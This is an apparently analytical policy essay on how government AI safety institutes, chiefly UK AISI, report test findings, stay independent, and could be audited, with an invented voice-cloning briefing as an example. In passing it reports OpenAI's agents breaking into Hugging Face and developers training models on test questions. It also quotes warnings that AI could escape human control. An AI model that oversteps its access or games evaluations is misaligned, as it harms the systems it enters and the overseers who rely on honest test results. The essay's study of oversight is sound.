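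| | Who tests | Who can order the developer to act | How the government can respond to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK AISI, by agreement | No authority with a general power over frontier models | Warn possible victims, criticise the developer publicly or propose a law |
| EU | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The European Commission | Restrict the model or fine the provider |
| US | CAISI, by agreement | Not CAISI, though the Commerce Department can control exports | Apply export controls or political pressure |

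The American approach can be very fast, but developers can't easily predict it, and officials may be protecting a commercial or diplomatic interest as well as the public. Export controls restrict who may receive a model, which is a poor substitute for requiring the developer to fix it.

Germany still has to decide how its institute will pass on its findings. Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action, when the institute should involve the national agencies or the EU AI Office, and when the government should tell the public. He warns that without answers, the institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

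### Whether testers should also enforce

The best argument for having one organisation do both testing and enforcement is that a finding can get lost between two. The people who ran the test know how strong the evidence is and whether the developer's fix works. If they can also order the fix, they don't have to persuade another authority that may have no AI specialists. With enforcement powers, the institute also wouldn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

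One argument for separating testing from enforcement, familiar from the German debate, is that developers tell scientists more than they tell an enforcer. Enforcement also changes the work, because a result that may lead to a fine has to meet a legal standard of proof, and the company must have a chance to answer it. Under those conditions, testers will find it hard to publish a result within six days and be honest about its uncertainty. They may also avoid new methods that a court might question, even though new models often need them.

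An enforcement agency also has to defend its past decisions. If it has restricted a model, its testers may hesitate to report that the danger was smaller than they first thought.

Separation is the better choice for most countries, provided that someone is required to respond to the institute's findings. Britain has the separation but no such requirement. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Its position would be more secure if another body were responsible for acting on its findings.

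A government can arrange this with a short handover rule:

- The institute sends each serious finding to the developer and to one named authority. The authority gets a general description of the danger, without confidential details about the developer unless the danger is immediate.
- The authority decides within a fixed period, perhaps five working days for an urgent finding, whether to act. If it needs evidence from the developer, it uses its own powers to get it.
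- The authority records its decision and reasons, and publishes them once this no longer helps an attacker.
- If no authority has the necessary powers, a named minister has to answer instead and tell parliament about the gap.

The rule requires an authority that does nothing to give its reasons, but it doesn't have to agree with the testers. It may have good reasons, for example that the remedy's drawbacks would outweigh the harm.

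### A one-page briefing

The page that goes to the named authority or minister should begin with the decision, because a busy reader may get no further. It should separate what happened in the test from what the institute thinks will happen outside it, since these often deserve different levels of confidence. It should also list what wasn't tested. In April 2026 the institute disclosed in its full report that its test had no defenders, but other people left this out of the letters they wrote from the report.

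The page follows Pielke's distinction by giving several options and the main drawback of each. If the minister wants a recommendation, the institute can add one and mark it as its own judgement. The finding, the pension service and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should callers still be able to change their bank details after passing only a voice check? Please reply by 14 December 2026. |
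| Claim | A free AI model can copy a person's voice from 30 seconds of recording well enough to pass the pension service's telephone check. |
| Evidence | We copied the voices of 30 volunteers and made one attempt with each. The check accepted 21 of them, or 70% (95% interval: 52–83%). |
| Confidence | High that the model can beat the check. Moderate, about 65%, that criminals will steal at least one pension this way by the end of June 2027. |
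| Not tested | Calls that a suspicious member of staff takes over, voices of people over 80, bad telephone lines, and whether the fraud team would stop the payment later. |
| Option A | Stop all changes of bank details by telephone. This closes the gap but shuts out people who can't go online or visit an office. |
| Option B | Keep the voice check, then ring the customer back on the number already on file. This makes calls longer and fails if the criminal controls that telephone. |
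| Option C | Change nothing yet, and search recent calls for copied voices. This costs least but leaves the gap open. |
| Expires | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the check or a much better voice model comes out. |
| Contact | The name and direct number of the person who led the test. |

The expiry date stops officials from quoting an old result as if it were current. On that date, the institute repeats the test, confirms the finding still holds, or withdraws it. The date also discourages delay, because a minister who waits until April will need new evidence before deciding.

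The minister's office should write the chosen option and a one-sentence reason at the bottom of the page and send it back. If the minister chooses option C and somebody steals a pension in February, the record will show what the institute knew, what it told the minister, and why the check stayed in use.

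## Judging independence and results

A minister's written reply shows what happened to one finding, but to judge a whole institute, an outsider also needs to know whether its staff were free to report their findings, whether those findings were correct, and whether anything changed as a result. UK AISI is the best example to work through because it has published more than its counterparts.

### Independence from ministers

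A state body can't be wholly independent of the state. Wählisch accepts that decisions about acceptable risks are political, but argues that scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. In its 2025–26 annual report, UK AISI's department, DSIT (2026), lists two of its parts as "functionally independent": the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council. UK AISI is not one of them, so its independence depends largely on how ministers choose to behave.

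If a minister can replace the director at will, the director has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and the minister rarely needs to censor a report. The usual safeguard is an open competition and a fixed term of perhaps five years, with published reasons for any early dismissal. This makes a poor director harder to remove, and the competition can leave the post empty for months. A director who published something unwelcome and then served out the term would be evidence that the safeguard works. UK AISI has no such example yet, partly because an interim director with no fixed term led it for much of 2025–26.

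A government can also apply this pressure less visibly, through the budget. If it guarantees money for several years, a minister can't punish an awkward report in the next budget. An auditor can check whether the guarantee held by comparing the promised budget with the actual one after a report that embarrassed ministers. UK AISI received £240 million in 2025, but it is hard to name a report that has tested whether ministers would stick to that settlement. The drawback of a guarantee is that the government may be stuck with a mediocre institute, so it should plan a review halfway through.

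The question of who controls publication came up in November 2026, when UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that might soon build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and reports their view that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, including the directors' statement that they were "highly uncertain". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he had asked the institute to publish the letter.

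The directors' letter is good evidence of influence but weak evidence of independence. It was blunt and became public within a day, but the prime minister decided to publish it, and it supported the international agreement he was promoting. UK AISI also published a frank account of its July 2026 testing incident, but the incident embarrassed the testers more than the ministers.

A better arrangement would let the director decide what to publish. A minister could delay a report only for a stated security reason and for a limited time. Ministers would lose control over when reports appear, which they would dislike most when a report is likely to frighten the public or investors. The institute should publish a yearly count of delayed and withheld reports. If the count is zero, an auditor should ask whether staff have stopped proposing awkward subjects.

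### Independence from companies

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described UK AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. That is true of their employer, which has no AI model to sell, but the institute still needs AI companies' models and recruits many people from those companies.

Because access is voluntary, a developer could respond to forceful criticism by withholding its next model from the institute. A legal right to test would reduce this risk, though companies might then volunteer less, and the dispute of autumn 2026 showed that a foreign government can also obstruct access. An auditor can look for pressure from developers by listing the institute's critical findings about each one and checking whether its next model arrived later or with less time for testing. Readers can begin this check with UK AISI's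 cyber evaluations, which name models and companies, but not with its Frontier AI Trends Report, which leaves them unnamed.

Secrecy agreements are harder to assess from outside. A Bloomberg columnist writes in Mint that UK AISI's staff sign strict ones, that they talk privately about their worries over new systems, and that many want more government intervention. Civil servants rarely criticise policy in public anyway, so this doesn't prove that the agreements have suppressed a finding. An agreement should protect commercial secrets and dangerous details, but state that a tester may take a serious concern to a named official outside the institute or to a parliamentary committee in private. The institute could show that this channel works by publishing how many people used it and how long they waited for an answer. One drawback is that developers may share less if more people can see what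 they share.

Staff who came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may want to go back. A UK parliamentary committee letter raised concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role. Clifford was an adviser, not a tester, but a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a similar reason to judge it leniently.

To protect its independence, the institute should require a paid waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have tested. Six months at UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 would cost £72,500 a person, and the wait might put off recruits who planned a short stay. The institute should also publish how many staff join from and leave for each employer, and how many tests staff stood aside from. If nobody ever stands aside at an institute with so many former company employees, the rule requiring it probably isn't working.

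### Activity, quality and effect

Most official praise for UK AISI is for its activity. In the annual report, the permanent secretary calls it the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research, and cites more than 30 models tested, over 100 technical staff, the Trends Report and access agreements with the major developers. Adam Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, also wrote proudly of the institute's achievements, but he was its director and had joined only a few months before.

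These figures show that the institute is busy. But the number of models is probably a running total, since the Trends Report had already drawn on research into more than 30 systems by December 2025. A quick test of a released chatbot also counts the same as weeks of work on an unreleased model.

The department's own performance measure doesn't show how well UK AISI is doing. The annual report places UK AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the percentage of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. UK AISI could make a major discovery about loss of control, or close, without changing that percentage. The department also replaced its priority outcomes in December 2025, after a change of minister, and had never published its plan for the earlier ones. Readers of the report therefore have no target from the start of the year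 to compare with the results.

The annual report's ten principal risks don't specifically include losing access to AI models, although "geopolitical conditions" could cover it. Less than six months after the reporting year ended, UK AISI lacked access to an important model.

#### Quality

To judge quality, an auditor should ask whether other teams get the same results and whether the tests measure the right things. UK AISI does fairly well on replication. American testers have used its simulated network, other institutes run its software, and it registered its persuasion experiments before collecting data. The best single measure would be the share of its main findings that another team has tried to reproduce, counting failed attempts. An outside review of the July incident would also help, if the reviewers can publish without the institute's approval.

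It is less certain whether the tests measure the right things. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, which drew on conversations with dozens of people working on evaluations, concluded that tests are of some use for exploring what a model can do, but are not enough to determine whether a product is safe for people in real conditions. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which it does well. UK AISI has always said it doesn't declare systems safe, so this criticism applies mainly to people who cite its tests as proof of safety.

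#### Effect

The clearest effects on public decisions are the letters from ministers and the communications regulator that cited the Mythos test. Most of the evidence of effects on companies comes from UK AISI itself. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in showing that his team's work is effective.

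UK AISI's experts now need much longer to get round biological safeguards on some models, but that can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice and how much the developers would have made anyway.

#### What parliament has been able to check

As technology secretary, Peter Kyle promised to keep both Houses of Parliament up to date on the institute's work, which leaves ministers to choose what Parliament hears. Members have asked for more. In the letter that mentions Clifford, the committee also asks whether voluntary commitments are still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the model that Anthropic had reportedly withheld.

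These questions were all worth asking, but parliament could not tell from the answers whether the tests are any good. To judge the tests, a committee needs a technical adviser with clearance to read unpublished results.

### The claim of dozens of vulnerabilities

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that UK AISI has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing frontier models before release. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told parliament that testing had found "a large number", according to Parallel Parliament. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) adds that the institute helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used.

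The claim is plausible, given that UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. But "dozens" is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as one vulnerability. If one trick works on five models, the institute could count it as one vulnerability or five. The total also rises when testers get better, models get worse, or developers send more models. A more useful report would group the weaknesses by severity and include how many the developers fixed and how many fixes survived a second test.

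An evaluation should also estimate what would have happened without the institute. The developer might have found some of the weaknesses itself, and private testers or the American centre might have found others. UK AISI probably adds the most where a test needs classified knowledge.

An auditor could measure how much the institute's tests add to what a developer already knows. Before a test, the developer would give a third party a sealed list of the weaknesses it knew about. Afterwards, the third party would compare that list with the institute's findings. Developers may resist, because the list would also reveal known weaknesses they had not fixed.

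A second method is to let two teams test the same model without talking to each other. Suppose UK AISI finds 24 weaknesses and a private team finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. (The numbers are invented.) The private team would have found half of UK AISI's 24 anyway, so the institute added 12. Ecologists use the same kind of comparison to estimate animal populations, and it gives a rough total:

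total ≈ (first team's findings × second team's findings) ÷ findings in common = (24 × 18) ÷ 12 = 36

Together the teams found 30 different weaknesses, so about six remain. The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The method also can't show whether an attacker would have found and used a weakness before somebody fixed it.

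### What UK AISI should become

By October 2026 Taylor was asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. People who wanted it to change disagreed about what it lacked.

#### An anchor for private testing firms

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to support a British "assurance" industry, meaning firms that test and verify AI systems for customers. They think the institute can no longer count on early access and needs to be useful in other ways. It could help the government decide what to require from firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify those that qualify. An £11 million government fund already supports new assurance technology.

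By one estimate, the industry now provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year. The government has estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Even over six years, a twentyfold increase would require growth of about 65% a year, so the government's estimate is a weak basis for redesigning an institute.

The main objection is a conflict of interest. An institute that helps British firms win contracts will find it awkward to report that those firms' tests are poor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that giving the institute this role would need a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate. UK AISI could write technical requirements and maintain its software without that conflict, as long as another part of government promotes the firms.

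#### A regulator, or a tester with legal powers

The Bloomberg columnist wants to give UK AISI "more teeth", asking what use it is to monitor a dangerous technology without being able to stop it. She compares the institute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can ground aircraft, but the IAEA is the better model for UK AISI, because it inspects nuclear sites under agreed rights, reports what it finds and leaves penalties to other bodies.

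The political case for binding rules is that the governing party promised them. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, quotes Labour's 2024 manifesto, which pledged binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. He argues that the abilities behind the pledge were hypothetical in 2024 and that models have since acquired them. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, also notes that the new government had promised binding rules but had not yet introduced them.

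According to ITPro, Narayan replied in August that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism" and that Britain's early access to models was already unusual. The access dispute a few weeks later weakened that argument. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

A stronger reply, from the Tony Blair Institute, is that experts disagree about which risks are most pressing and how best to test for them, so it is unclear what the law should require. That is a good reason to keep detailed safety thresholds out of a statute, but a much weaker reason not to require access for testing, because testing is how the government would reduce the uncertainty.

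#### A research centre

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want UK AISI to take on neglected research problems. They suggest working on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and on verification, meaning technology for checking whether a company or country is keeping an agreement about AI. They think Britain could be an honest broker because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, makes the same case by analogy with nuclear arms control. He runs a company that works on verification and discloses this interest.

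Verification research will be most valuable if there is an agreement to verify. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part. If either stays out, verification technology could still help two companies or a few allies check each other, but that would be much less valuable.

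Some critics would also dispute the label "honest broker". *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the American research group AI Now Institute, criticised UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. A Chinese official might well share that suspicion.

Research is still the safest of these roles to expand, because the institute already has the staff and doesn't need a new law. But it can't replace testing, because researchers' understanding of the problem will gradually become outdated if they never work with the newest models.

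### An earlier body: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Britain set up an AI advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, five years before UK AISI. The government announced it in the November 2017 budget and founded it in 2018 inside the ministry then responsible for digital policy. It had an outside chair, Roger Taylor, and a board of independent experts. Its job was to advise ministers on data and AI and to find gaps in the rules. Ministers planned to give it its own legal basis later but never did.

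The centre first became known for long reviews, including one in 2020 on bias in algorithmic decisions. It then turned to practical tools. It helped create a standard form on which public bodies record how they use algorithms, and in December 2021 it published a plan for a British AI assurance industry.

The centre gradually lost its independence. It moved to the new science ministry in 2023, and its advisory board ended that September. By February 2024 it was an ordinary part of the ministry, and that month the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, after about six years under its original name.

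The centre's practical work survived, but its independent board, public identity and promised legal basis did not. Government departments still use the transparency standard, and the government's 2025 roadmap and the £11 million fund follow on from the assurance plan. Officials could use the standard and the plan regardless of who wrote them, but nobody in government needed the centre to speak independently.

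UK AISI is larger, and developers and security agencies find its testers useful, so it should be harder to absorb. But it has no statutory basis either. If it were reorganised, its software and test methods would probably survive, but its freedom to publish would depend on whoever took it over.

### A scorecard for an auditor

The last two columns apply the scorecard to UK AISI as of December 2026. "Partly" means the public can see some of the answer but not enough to give a mark.

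| Entry | Can the public fill it in? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can ministers dismiss the director without giving reasons? | Partly | The director's contract |
| How much money is guaranteed after this year? | Partly | The yearly breakdown of the £240 million |
| How many reports did ministers delay or stop? | No | Drafts and correspondence with ministers |
| Which developers refused access, and when? | Partly | All requests for access and the replies |
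| How many staff moved to or from AI companies, and who stood aside from which tests? | No | Staff records and the register of interests |
| How many models did the institute test this year, and for how long? | Partly | A dated list of tests |
| How many main findings did another team reproduce? | Partly | All attempts, including failed ones |
| How many serious weaknesses were new to the developer? | No | The developer's sealed list |
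| How many did the developer fix, and did the fixes hold? | No | Reports to developers and results of second tests |
| Which public decisions changed? | Partly | Private briefings and ministers' written replies |

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for parliament, could get many of the missing entries because it has a legal right to see departments' records. It could publish totals without naming a model or describing a weakness. But it has no general right to see a developer's internal files, so the access agreement would have to require the sealed list.
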